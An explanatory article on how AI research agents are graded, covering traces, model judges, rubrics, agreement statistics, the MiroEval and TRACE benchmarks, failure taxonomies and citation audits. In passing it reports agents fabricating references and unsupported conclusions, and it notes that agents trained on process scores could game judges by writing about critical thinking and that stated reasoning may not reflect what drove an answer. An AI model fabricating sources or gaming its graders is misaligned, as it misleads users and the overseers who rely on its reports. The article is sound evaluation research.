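# Grading how AI agents do research, and the limits of using AI models as the graders

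## Research agents, their records and the models that grade them

A research agent is an AI system that carries out a research task over many steps, using tools such as web search and code, and produces a report or paper. A large language model, a program that produces text in reply to a prompt, does the planning and writing. Software around the model passes its requests to a search engine or code interpreter and returns the results, so each step can depend on earlier results. *Deep Research*, a survey by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), describes a progression in what these systems can do. The simplest find the right source and extract a short answer. More capable ones write structured reports that combine many sources and handle conflicts between them. The most ambitious propose hypotheses, run experiments and write papers.

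Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Scoring is the hard part for research agents, and another language model now usually does it.

### What a run leaves behind

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in a survey also called *Deep Research*, divide a run into planning, turning the plan into search queries, exploring the web and writing the report. Suppose someone asks an agent whether later school start times raise teenagers' exam marks. The run below and its three studies are invented.

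| Step | What the agent does | What comes of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes a plan: find studies of exam marks, then compare their results | A list of two sub-tasks |
| 2 | Searches for studies of start times and marks | Ten links, each with a two-line extract |
| 3 | Opens Study A and Study B | A: marks rose by 3 points out of 100. B: no change |
| 4 | Searches again and finds Study C, but does not open it | The extract gives a rise of 5 points |
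| 5 | Saves the three results in a notes file and runs a short script to average them | 2.7 points |
| 6 | Writes a 900-word report that cites all three studies | Main finding: a gain of 2.7 points |

The trace is the record of the run: the agent's stated reasoning, its tool calls (the requests it sent to the search engine, the browser and the interpreter) and what the tools returned. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, gives "transcript" and "trajectory" as other names for it. The artefacts are the files the run leaves behind, here the notes and the script. Most users read only the final report, where Study C has a citation and a number just like the other two studies, and only the trace shows that the agent never opened the Study C paper.

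Real traces are much longer. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026), an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made an average of about six searches per task on its first attempt, visited 96 web pages and wrote 2,140 words with 29 citations. With a different model, the averages were 23 searches, 263 pages, 5,765 words and 49 citations. Agents that run experiments also leave artefacts such as code, data, logs and result tables. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents between 2 and 12 hours to improve a piece of software or a model. They told each agent to save a version of its work after every round and keep an experiment journal, so that they could later reconstruct how it reached its result.

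### Why models do the grading

Some research questions have an answer key. For example, a grader can check an agent's figure for what a company earned in a given quarter against the correct one. A coding agent's work is similarly easy to check, because the program either passes its tests or fails them. This kind of marking works well for Shi and colleagues' simplest systems, which extract short answers.

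A report on school start times has no single correct answer. Anthropic gives three reasons: experts may disagree about whether a synthesis is comprehensive, the correct answer changes as the underlying sources change, and long, open-ended outputs leave more room for mistakes. One expert might expect the report to cover ten studies and another only the best three. A new trial could overturn the conclusion next month. A good researcher might also refuse to average the three results because the studies measured different things, and a grader using a key that lists "2.7 points" would mark that researcher wrong.

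Experts are the obvious alternative, but they are slow. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), they took 45 to 50 minutes to rank three reports on the same question, or 90 minutes when they also marked each criterion separately. A benchmark with 100 questions and ten agents produces 1,000 reports. At those rates, experts would need roughly 250 to 280 hours to rank them, or 500 hours if they also gave the separate marks. Each report would get only one expert's opinion, and the developers would need experts to grade again whenever they changed an agent.

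Reading traces is no quicker. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), seven experts each spent more than 300 hours looking for errors in a set of 2,790 traces. That comes to at least 45 minutes of expert time per trace, even though language models had already flagged possible errors for the experts to check.

Model judges remove most of this cost. A model judge is an AI model prompted to grade another system's work. The practice is usually called LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model), a name that goes back to Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They and others had already tried the idea, but theirs was the first systematic study. They wanted to grade chatbots on open-ended questions. Human grading was slow and costly, and older automatic measures, which count the words an answer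 shares with a reference answer, worked badly on such questions.

Their test used 80 questions, six chatbots and 58 human graders, mostly graduate students. When ties were excluded, GPT-4 and the humans preferred the same answer in 85% of comparisons, while two humans agreed with each other in 81%. With ties included, the figures for the opening questions fell to 66% and 63%. The result gave model judges credibility, but it concerned people's preferences between chat replies, and nobody in the study had to check a long report against dozens of sources. Model judges are now used for that harder job too. Hwang and colleagues list twelve benchmarks for research reports, all of which use a model judge.

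### What a judge receives and returns

In pointwise judging, the judge scores one piece of work by itself. Its prompt contains the question, the answer and an instruction naming the qualities to consider. Zheng and colleagues' prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge returns a short explanation and a rating from 1 to 10. The scale has no fixed reference points, so a 7 from one model may not equal a 7 from another, and two reports of slightly different quality may both get a 7.

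In pairwise judging, the judge compares two answers instead of rating each on a scale. It receives the question and both answers, then returns an explanation and a verdict that one is better or that they tie. This requires more judgments. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so comparing every pair on 100 questions takes 4,500 verdicts, while pointwise judging takes 1,000 ratings. With either method, the prompt may also include a reference answer, which helps with mathematics problems but has the same problem as an answer key when the task is open-ended.

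A rubric breaks the judgement into parts. It is a list of criteria, often with weights, and the judge receives it together with the question and the report. It returns a mark for each criterion, and ordinary arithmetic does the rest:

score = (weight 1 × mark 1) + (weight 2 × mark 2) + …, where the weights add up to 1.

For the school report, a rubric might give a weight of 0.4 to finding the relevant studies, 0.3 to saying where they disagree and 0.3 to explaining how the average was calculated. Marks of 8, 2 and 5 out of 10 then give a total of 3.2 + 0.6 + 1.5 = 5.3 out of 10. The second mark is low because the report hides Study B's finding of no change. If the judge can only pass or fail each criterion and passes only the first, the same report scores 0.4 out of 1.

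A model often writes the rubric as well as applying it. In the MiroMind Team's *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark with marks from 0 to 10, a model reads each task, adds criteria specific to it and sets the weights before any marking begins. A rubric makes a judgement easier to inspect, but the judge must still decide whether the school report "says where the studies disagree".

In all these forms, a judge can grade only what its prompt contains. A judge given only the question and the report cannot tell that the agent took Study C's figure from a search extract. But the prompt can include more. The pairwise judge in *ArenaFlow* (2026), a method for training agents, receives each agent's research plan and complete log of tool calls along with its final answer.

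### Outcome and process

Outcome evaluation grades only what the agent hands in, while process evaluation uses the agent's trace or artefacts to grade how it worked. The same run can pass one and fail the other.

If the extract for Study C was accurate, the report's figure is a correct average, each citation leads to a real paper, and an outcome grader has no reason to mark the report down for accuracy. But the agent was careless to rely on two lines of text without checking who took part in the study or what it measured. On another question, the same habit could put a false number into the report.

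Suppose a second agent opens all three papers and notices that Study C measured hours of sleep rather than exam marks. It drops the study, searches for a replacement, finds none, and records in its notes that the two remaining studies disagree, probably because one school moved its start by an hour and the other by ten minutes. Then it writes a vague page that calls the evidence mixed and cites a single source. An outcome grader would rightly give this report a low score, but the fault lies in the writing. The research was better than the first agent's. *MiroEval* cites both kinds of mismatch between research and report as its reason for scoring the process separately.

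Agents often reach the right answer despite making errors along the way. Wang and colleagues ran three models in two agent frameworks on 465 questions with known answers, and the experts marked each stretch of a trace where the agent relied on a mistaken or unsupported claim that affected its path to the answer. At least one such error appeared in 97.3% of the runs that ended in a wrong answer and 36.9% of the runs that ended in the right one. Across all runs the figure was 67.7%, which implies that about half the runs succeeded and that nearly one run in five reached a correct answer by a faulty route. These questions had short answers that could be checked against a key. An open-ended report has no key, so the same faults would be harder to notice from the report alone.

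A developer also learns different things from the two kinds of grading. Li and colleagues point out that two agents can get the same score on an experimental task even if one found a good direction early and the other found it only after long trial and error. The developer can't tell from the score which agent needs help with ideas.

Most people use research agents on questions whose answers they don't already know, so they have to decide whether to trust a report they cannot easily check. How the agent worked is part of the evidence for that decision. Grading only outcomes also has merit, because someone who needs one correct figure has little reason to care how the agent found it, and a process grader with a fixed idea of good research may penalize an unusual method that works. Good research also involves a fair number of false starts, so Wang and colleagues' experts did not count failed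 searches, tentative guesses or mistakes that the agent later corrected as errors.

### Comparing a judge with people

Before relying on a model judge, researchers usually compare its verdicts with those of human experts. Most of these comparisons use one of three statistics.

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians each sort 20 recordings of a baby's heartbeat into normal and abnormal. They agree that 6 are abnormal and 11 are normal, so their percentage agreement is 17 out of 20, or 85%.

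Some of that agreement would arise even if both doctors were guessing. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The first doctor calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the second 45%. If each assigned labels at random at those rates, both would say "abnormal" in 0.30 × 0.45 = 13.5% of cases and "normal" in 0.70 × 0.55 = 38.5%, so they would agree 52% of the time by chance. Their observed agreement is 85%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

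The correction matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. If a lenient judge passes all 20 criteria in a rubric and an expert passes 18, they agree on 90% of the criteria, a higher rate than the two doctors reached. But chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0, meaning the judge has shown no ability to tell a met criterion from an unmet one.

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If an expert ranks four agents A, B, C, D and a judge ranks them A, C, B, D, the rankings differ on only one of the six pairs, B and C, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. A version called tau-b adjusts for ties. With few agents, tau can easily be high by chance.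 A judge that ranked three agents at random would reproduce the expert's order one time in six.

Agreement between graders can be measured at the system level, by comparing how they order the agents after averaging over many questions, or at the instance level, by comparing their judgments of individual reports. Averaging lets a grader's random mistakes cancel out, so a grader can put the agents in the right order and still be unreliable on individual reports.

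All of these statistics measure agreement between a judge and a person, not whether the verdict is correct. The person may have read the report without the trace, or ranked it by overall preference without checking its sources. Even close agreement with experts therefore doesn't settle the main question of what a model judge's score shows about the quality of the research.

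## From the log of a run to a process score

A raw log is hard to grade because it mixes search queries, page text, error messages and the agent's notes to itself, and every product formats these differently. *MiroEval*, released in March 2026 by MiroMind, a company that also builds research agents, converts each log into a standard form before grading it.

### Units, findings and marks

The first step is to split the log into units that each cover one task, such as planning, searching, reading a source or correcting a mistake. The next steps are to identify which units depend on earlier ones and to list the main findings. The result for the invented run on school start times might look like this.

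| Unit | Depends on | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan the comparison | – | None |
| 2. Search for studies | 1 | None |
| 3. Read Studies A and B | 2 | Marks rose by 3 points in A and did not change in B |
| 4. Search again and find Study C | 1 | The extract gives a rise of 5 points |
| 5. Average the results | 3, 4 | 2.7 points |

A judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then scores the process on five qualities. Breadth is the range of sources and viewpoints the agent explored, and depth is how far it followed up what it found. Refinement means revising earlier conclusions as evidence comes in, critical thinking means weighing how reliable that evidence is, and efficiency means avoiding repeated searches and unused material. The school agent would score reasonably well on efficiency, but badly on depth and critical thinking because it never opened Study C.

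The other half of the score compares the findings with the report. One mark covers whether the report includes the main findings. Another covers traceability, which is whether the record of the run supports the report's main conclusions. The school report's traceability mark would fall if it added that later starts reduce truancy, because no step of the run looked into that. The last mark is for handling contradictions, and the agent would do badly on it because it averaged Studies A and B without asking why they disagreed.

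The process score combines the two halves:

process score = α × (average of the five qualities) + (1 − α) × (average of the three comparison marks).

An α of 0.5 reproduces the published scores. MiroMind's best agent, MiroThinker-H1, works out as follows on the 70 text-only tasks:

- five qualities: (74.9 + 64.9 + 72.2 + 69.1 + 71.0) / 5 = 70.4
- comparison with the report: (87.0 + 63.3 + 86.4) / 3 = 78.9
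- process score: 0.5 × 70.4 + 0.5 × 78.9 = 74.7.

The choice of α affects which agent ranks first. OpenAI's agent has the higher average on the five qualities, 72.0, but MiroThinker-H1 leads because its report matches its process more closely. With α above 0.75, OpenAI's agent would come first.

### Results for 13 systems

The outcome score in the last column is the average of a judge's mark for the report and a factuality score, which reflects how many of the report's factual claims a checking agent could confirm.

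| System | Five qualities | Findings reach report | Traceability | Process score | Outcome score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-H1 | 70.4 | 87.0 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 78.9 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 72.0 | 83.6 | 59.0 | 73.1 | 78.6 |
| MiroThinker-1.7 | 70.1 | 83.7 | 59.4 | 72.7 | 76.9 |
| MiroThinker-1.7-mini | 66.6 | 79.7 | 56.3 | 68.5 | 75.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 68.2 | 72.9 | 50.6 | 67.1 | 71.3 |
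| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66.0 | 77.4 | 53.0 | 67.1 | 67.5 |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 64.8 | 81.0 | 47.1 | 66.0 | 68.6 |
| ChatGLM Agent | 64.2 | 77.1 | 51.4 | 65.6 | 65.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65.8 | 70.7 | 46.8 | 64.2 | 70.6 |
| Manus-1.6-Max | 60.8 | 75.1 | 51.3 | 64.2 | 64.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus | 70.2 | 59.6 | 39.7 | 61.1 | 66.5 |
| Grok | 56.1 | 74.6 | 42.2 | 58.3 | 61.2 |
| Doubao | 53.9 | 65.7 | 36.8 | 53.1 | 64.6 |

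Most systems searched widely but followed up less. Claude's agent had the highest score for breadth, 79.1, but scored only 58.8 for depth. Among the stronger systems, depth scores varied more than breadth scores, from 41.6 for Doubao to 67.3 for OpenAI.

Every system scored much higher on carrying its findings into the report than on basing the report's conclusions on those findings. The gap was 24 points for MiroThinker-H1 and 29 for Doubao. MiroMind concludes in its blog post on *MiroEval* that models "routinely make things up when writing", but concedes that unrecorded steps or unstated reasoning could also explain the gap. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

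The traceability marks of 37 to 63 also shouldn't be read as percentages of sentences. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, counted individual claims in both the reports and the summaries that agents wrote along the way. They tested six agents on 100 questions chosen because they tend to provoke errors. Between 10% and 15% of the claims had no support in anything the agent had retrieved. A further 7% to 21% cited a document that did not support them, although another retrieved document did. Those rates are serious, but they suggest a smaller problem than the traceability marks do. One likely reason is that a single unsupported step can leave a major conclusion untraceable even if most sentences around it are sound.

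### Process scores and outcome scores

*MiroEval* calls process quality a reliable predictor of outcome because the two have a correlation of 0.88 across the 13 systems (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none). The rounded scores in the table above give about 0.86.

Much of this correlation comes from the four leading systems, three of which are MiroMind's own. The correlation is 0.77 without MiroMind's three and 0.62 without OpenAI's agent as well. With only nine systems left, a correlation of 0.62 could plausibly arise by chance. Removing the best systems narrows the range of scores, which weakens almost any correlation, so these lower figures don't refute the link. But they do mean that the process score is a poor guide to the order in the middle of the table. Kimi and Manus, for example, have the same process score, but their outcome scores differ by more than six points.

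The two scores also partly overlap, because half of the process score depends on the report. But this matters little, since the five qualities alone, which concern only the process, still correlate with outcome at about 0.79.

A more serious worry is that the graders were related models. GPT-5.2 marked the process, GPT-5.1 marked the report and GPT-5-mini checked the facts. If these models share a bias towards a certain writing style, an agent that writes that way would score well on both process and report, regardless of the quality of its research.

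MiroMind responded by having Google's Gemini models regrade six of the systems. Overall scores rose by 13 to 17 points, and the overall ranking stayed the same. Process scores rose by 17 to 21 points, and MiroThinker-1.7 overtook OpenAI's agent on process alone. Absolute scores therefore depend heavily on the judge, and the same set of runs can get 75 from one model and 90 from another.

The regrading also allows a more direct test, using process marks from one family of judges and outcome marks from the other. Gemini's process marks correlate with the GPT outcome scores at 0.97 across the six systems, compared with 0.93 when GPT models supply both. A bias peculiar to GPT models therefore doesn't explain the link in this group. But the group has only six systems, three of them MiroMind's, and models from different companies may still share preferences.

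MiroMind ranked first, but half of the text-only tasks imitate questions that people put to its own agent during internal testing. On those 35 tasks, MiroThinker-H1 beat OpenAI's agent on process by 74.3 to 71.0. On the other 35, which a model generated from current web trends, the two tied at 75.1. MiroMind's agent may have an advantage on familiar kinds of question. But the imitated questions were also harder for nearly every system, so it may instead cope better with difficulty. The gap is also small, at about three points on 35 tasks.

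The benchmark's human study gives some further support. Five volunteers, whom the paper also calls experts, ranked ten systems on five questions, and their top three matched the benchmark's exactly. The paper reports a Kendall's tau of 0.91, but its published average ranks reverse three of the 45 pairs, which gives (42 − 3) / 45 = 0.87, still close agreement. However, the volunteers saw the report and the process together and ranked overall quality. Their rankings therefore support the overall order of the systems but do not show whether GPT-5.2 marks a research process as an expert would.

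### TRACE: a formula for the whole run

*TRACE* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) relies less on a judge's impression and more on a formula. It introduces a set of 650 questions with known answers, called DeepResearch-Bench, which is separate from the better-known DeepResearch Bench. Some questions contain traps, or plausible but misleading information. Each question also has a reference solution, a recorded series of steps that leads to the answer.

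Their main measure is the utility of a run:

utility = correctness × √(efficiency × cognitive quality).

Correctness is 1 if GPT-4-Turbo accepts the final answer and 0 if it does not, so a wrong answer scores 0 however good the research was. Efficiency compares the length of the run with its cost:

efficiency = (1 + 0.05 × ln T) / (1 + ln(total cost)),

where T is the number of steps and ln is the natural logarithm. The numerator gives a small bonus for solving tasks that need many steps. In the denominator, every action has a cost, and an unproductive action can cost up to 50% more. To decide whether an action was productive, a language model compares the meaning of what the tool returned with the meaning of the correct answer. The action counts as a gain if its result is closer to the answer than every earlier result. The extra charge applies when two actions in a row bring no gain, and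 it grows with the similarity of their results. An agent that keeps retrieving near-copies of the same useless page therefore pays the most.

Cognitive quality is the average of grounding and robustness. To score grounding, the method splits the final answer into claims. A model trained to judge whether one text supports another then estimates the probability that the cited evidence supports each claim. The grounding score is the geometric mean of these N probabilities, which is the Nth root of their product. Robustness is e^(−0.1 × d), where d is the average number of steps the agent needs to return to productive work after meeting a trap.

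Suppose a run takes 20 steps at a cost of 0.1 each, with no extra charges. The total cost is 2, so efficiency is (1 + 0.15) / (1 + 0.69) = 0.68. The answer contains four claims, each with a 0.95 probability of being supported, so grounding is 0.95. The agent needs three steps to recover from a trap, so robustness is 0.74. Together, grounding and robustness give a cognitive quality of 0.85. If the answer is right, the utility is √(0.68 × 0.85) = 0.76.

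If the probability for one of the four claims drops to 0.05, grounding falls to 0.46 and utility to 0.64. Chen and colleagues multiply efficiency by cognitive quality because they think a research process is only as good as its weakest part. But the formula doesn't fully follow that principle, since it averages grounding with robustness. In this example, a correct answer with no supporting evidence would still score 0.50.

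Their main result is that utility changes the ranking. DeepSeek-V3.1, a very large general model, answered 65.8% of the main question set correctly and had a utility of 0.65. AgentFounder-30B, a much smaller model trained for research tasks, answered 60.1% correctly and had a utility of 0.81. But 0.81 is hard to reconcile with the formula. Given AgentFounder's average efficiency and cognitive quality, a successful run should score about 0.89. Failed runs score 0, so its average over all runs should be near 0.54. The same estimate for DeepSeek is 0.50. AgentFounder would still lead, but by 0.04 instead of 0.16.

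*TRACE* also measures how much guidance an agent needs. The agent receives the opening part of the reference solution and continues from there. The minimum hint rate is the smallest fraction of the solution that lets it succeed in at least nine runs out of ten. If the solution has 20 steps and the agent needs the first five, its rate is 0.25. The rate is useful for comparing agents on questions so hard that nearly all of them fail. AgentFounder and DeepSeek each solved only two of 50 such questions unaided, but AgentFounder's hint rate was 0.22 and DeepSeek's was 0.35. An agent that would normally approach the question differently may look weaker than it is, because it has to continue somebody else's solution.

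The two methods reward different research, as the table shows.

| What happens in the run | *MiroEval* process score | *TRACE* utility |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer is wrong | No direct effect | Falls to 0 |
| The agent reads many more sources | Breadth may rise and efficiency may fall | Cost rises with each action |
| The report contains an unsupported conclusion | Traceability falls | Grounding falls |
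| Two sources disagree and the agent ignores it | The contradiction mark falls | No direct effect unless it delays recovery from a trap |

*TRACE* suits questions that have one answer, and it favours reaching that answer efficiently. It could not score the report on school start times, because it needs a correct answer to calculate whether a step was productive. *MiroEval* can score such a report, but it leaves most of the decisions to a judge.

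### Sorting the faults

A low score doesn't tell a developer what to fix. Several groups have therefore drawn up failure taxonomies, which sort faults into named types.

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classifies the failures in about 1,000 reports. Five language models proposed labels for what had gone wrong, and merging similar labels left 51. Over three rounds of coding, with experts annotating samples of the runs, the team reduced these to 14 types in three families: reasoning (28% of failures), retrieval (33%) and writing the report (39%). The most common type, at 19%, was fabrication, where an agent supplies professional-looking methods, terms or references that have no basis. Gathering too little outside information came next, at 16%. When the team compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with human experts on two agents, Krippendorff's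 alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance much as kappa does, averaged 0.82 and 0.85. That test covered the three families, so it is weaker evidence for the shares of the 14 types.

The team then converted its fault counts into scores with a generous formula. For 100 tasks, the score is 100 × cos(90° × faults / 100). Google's agent scored 89.8 for reasoning, which corresponds to 29 faults in 100 tasks. Subtracting the faults from 100 would have given it 71.

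How often a fault occurs is also a poor guide to how much harm it does. Wang and colleagues sorted the errors that their experts had marked into 18 types. Gaps in the evidence were the most frequent, but runs with such gaps failed less often than runs with any of several rarer faults, such as skipping a check or settling too early on one candidate answer. A developer who fixed the most frequent faults first could therefore start with the less damaging ones. Errors were also uncommon during searching, relative to how much of it agents do, and far more common when agents made decisions or wrote up the answer.

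All these methods depend on someone, usually a model, finding the faults in a trace. Wang and colleagues tested whether a model can do this on 1,000 of their labelled traces, each divided into about 12 stretches. When GPT-5.4 read a whole trace and listed the faulty stretches, it found about a third of them in the easier traces and under a quarter in the harder ones. Roughly half of the stretches it flagged were not faulty. It identified the first error in only 15% of traces.

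Results improved with a more structured procedure that lists the claims the agent relied on, checks each for support, and follows what the agent later built on them. GPT-5.4's F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right, rose from 34 to 52 out of 100. Finding the first error remained hard, at 21%. Newer models may do better, but the result supports breaking a log into units and findings before marking it, as *MiroEval* does. It also shows how much can go wrong in that step, which the benchmark's human study didn't test separately.

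### What a trace leaves out

Even a perfect grader can assess only what the trace contains. Companies often show users only some of an agent's steps, so outsiders have to work from those. For *MiroEval*, MiroMind collected runs through each product's public website and, where there was no structured log, pieced one together from what the page displayed. Zhan and colleagues did much the same and call their reconstructed traces "observable proxies" for what the agent did. They gave Grok no planning scores because its website did not show its planning. *MiroEval* gave Grok a process score of 58.3, the second lowest of the 13, which may partly reflect what the website displayed.

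This lowers traceability scores most. If an agent reads a paper and the website doesn't list it, every conclusion drawn from that paper looks unsupported. A company could raise its agent's score by displaying more steps, without changing how the agent works.

Developers with access to all of an agent's logs have an easier time, but the logs may have gaps. Wang and colleagues ran the agents themselves and still had to screen out traces with missing records or truncated tool results when they built their test set.

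The agent's stated reasoning is less reliable evidence than its tool calls. The software around the model records each search and each page returned, so a search in the log normally took place. The model writes the reasoning itself, and that text may not describe what actually led to the next step. An agent might recall from its training data that later start times help, accept that conclusion immediately, and then write several paragraphs about weighing the evidence. Its searches would be real and its citations might be accurate, but the research would not have influenced the answer. *MiroEval* reduces this risk for its 35 generated questions by keeping only those that a model answered poorly without searching, though an agent might still answer parts of a question from memory.

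The weakness would grow if developers trained agents on process scores, as Chen and colleagues propose doing with their utility measure. If a judge gives marks for critical thinking, the easiest way to earn them may be to write sentences about critical thinking. Marks based on recorded actions, such as whether the agent opened a paper before citing it, are harder to earn this way.

### Sound research by an unusual route

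Every process score reflects a view of what good research looks like. According to the case studies in *MiroEval*, the strongest runs set the scope early, read selectively, acknowledged conflicts and stayed within the evidence. One task was to find which companies hire the most graduates of leading Chinese universities. Although MiroThinker-H1's search was not the widest of the three agents compared, it did better because it recognized that the public data could not support a top-ten ranking and offered a list of likely major employers instead.

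Few researchers would object to that, but other cases are less clear. A specialist may know which single trial answers a question, read it closely and stop. This is excellent research, but a judge looking for breadth and step-by-step refinement would find little of either. *TRACE* is instead biased towards short runs. It could also misjudge a search that works by elimination, since ruling out nine wrong candidates may produce nothing that resembles the right answer until the end. The extra penalty for such steps is capped at 50%, but a slow recovery from a trap also lowers the robustness score.

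Measures can even conflict. Zhan and colleagues penalize agents for retrieving relevant material and then ignoring it. This favors agents that search narrowly, which would score poorly on a measure that rewards breadth. Salesforce's agent had by far the best score on their measure, probably because it retrieved less. It also got none of the 25 answerable questions in their closed-answer test right.

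Process scores probably use broad criteria that reward habits useful on most questions, such as checking sources, even if a specialist can sometimes skip them. The correlation between process scores and outcomes fits this. But a sound run may still get a low score because it is unusual. A direct test would have the judges score runs that experts consider sound but unconventional, but neither *MiroEval* nor *TRACE* reports one.

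The labelling rule that Wang and colleagues gave their experts avoids most of this problem because it counts only faulty claims that affect the path to the answer. The specialist who reads one trial and the agent that eliminates nine candidates both pass if each has evidence for its conclusions. The rule gives no credit for thoroughness, so it cannot replace a measure of breadth or depth, but graders can use it to find faults in a run without assuming that good research follows one route.

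## Measuring how well an agent finds and uses sources

More of retrieval can be counted than of any other part of a run. Software can count the searches in a trace, the pages the agent opened and the links in its report. It can also compare the links with the log. In the run on school start times, this would show that the agent cited Study C without opening it. But a person or a model still has to judge whether a page supports the sentence that cites it. Even search breadth, one of the qualities in *MiroEval*, requires some judgement, since ten pages may all repeat one press release.

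### What software can check by itself

The simplest test of a citation is whether the link works. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, applied this test to ten systems' answers to the 100 research tasks of *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025). When a web address failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy meant the page had once existed, and if there was none, they concluded that the system had probably invented the address.

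Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the cited web addresses failed, and 3% to 13% had apparently never existed. Google's deep research agent had the highest rate on both counts. For OpenAI's, 10% of links were dead, but about two-thirds of those had once worked. The check relies on an incomplete archive, so some of the addresses counted as invented may be real pages that it never saved. The check is still useful and takes little effort. In a separate test, three models cut their dead links to below 1% when they could run it on their own answers and correct them.

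However, a working link does not show that the source supports the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical research questions, used a model judge to check 4,649 citations to papers that exist. The judge rated 37% as fully supporting the claim, 47% as partly supporting it and 16% as not supporting it. A second judge rated 11% as not supporting it.

### Precision, recall and effective citations

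The standard measures of support come from Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, who had people check the citations of four early AI search engines:

- citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations
- citation recall = claims that their citations fully support / all claims about the outside world.

A citation that supports only part of a claim still counts towards precision if no single citation supports the whole claim but all of them together do. DeepResearch Bench adds the effective citation count, the number of claim-source pairs in which the source supports the claim.

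The invented paragraph below has four claims and five citations.

| Claim | Cited pages | What the pages contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Marks rose by 3 points at a school that opened an hour later | Study A | The whole claim |
| 2. Marks did not change at a school that opened ten minutes later | Study B, a bus timetable | Study B has the whole claim, the timetable none of it |
| 3. Pupils slept longer and missed fewer lessons | A sleep survey, an attendance report | Each has half of the claim |
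| 4. Most teachers prefer later starts | None | – |

Only the timetable fails, so precision is 4/5 = 80%. The first three claims have full support, so recall is 3/4 = 75%. The effective citation count is 4 if the grader splits claim 3 and matches each half to its own page. If the grader tests each page against the whole claim, both pages fail and the count is 2.

Precision and recall should be read together because an agent can raise one at the expense of the other. An agent that cites every page after every sentence gets high recall but poor precision, while one that adds a citation only to a single, easily supported sentence gets high precision but poor recall. The effective count doesn't penalize bad citations, so a long report with many of them can still score higher than a short, careful report if it also contains more good ones.

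Benchmarks also define the same metric differently. In *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), a citation counts as precise if it supports at least one claim in its sentence, and citations in neighbouring sentences can also support a sentence. Scores with the same name may therefore not be comparable across benchmarks.

### FACT, step by step

One half of DeepResearch Bench, called FACT, checks citations, and the other half grades the quality of the report. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash makes every decision left to a model.

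| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Extract | Lists each claim in the report with the address it cites | Model |
| 2. Remove duplicates | Keeps one claim when several state the same fact from the same page | Model |
| 3. Fetch | Downloads the text of each page | Software |
| 4. Judge | Marks each pair "support" or "not support" | Model |
| 5. Count | Calculates the two scores | Arithmetic |

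The first score, citation accuracy, is the share of pairs marked "support" in each task, averaged over all tasks. A report with no citations scores 0. The second is the average number of effective citations per task. Du and colleagues compared the model's verdicts with human verdicts on 100 pairs. The model agreed with 96% of the human "support" verdicts and 92% of the "not support" verdicts. This check covers step 4 but not the claims the model might miss or misread in step 1.

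| Agent (spring 2025) | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per task |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 |

Perplexity's agent scores highest on accuracy, and Google's has by far the most effective citations. Neither score includes claims without a citation, so step 1 would drop the claim about teachers in the invented paragraph. FACT therefore measures a form of precision but not recall, and an agent could raise its accuracy by deleting its weakest citations while keeping the claims.

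### Why audits give different figures

Later audits of similar systems have produced much lower figures. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models. Among the 11 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of cited pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of citations passed a fact check.

Part of the gap may come from the grading rules. When a citation stands at the end of a passage, the grading software applies it to every uncited sentence before it, including some the agent may not have meant it to cover. The judge also fails any claim whose support is uncertain.

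The same study found that accuracy fell as agents searched more. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that passed fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models confuse facts when they have more pages to combine. Longer reports may also have longer uncited passages, which would contribute to the fall because of the study's attribution rule.

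A citation can fail even if the agent didn't invent anything. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which several agents pass notes to one another. For each sentence the writing agent produces, a model looks for supporting passages in the notes that agent received, then checks whether those passages had citations and whether the agent kept those citations.

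In Nvidia's AI-Q, 85% of the errors in final reports came from the main agent, which assembles the report. Only about 31% of that agent's errors were statements that its notes didn't fully support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as dropping a source or relying on a note that had no source. These errors need different fixes, but a reader can't tell them apart by clicking on a citation's link.

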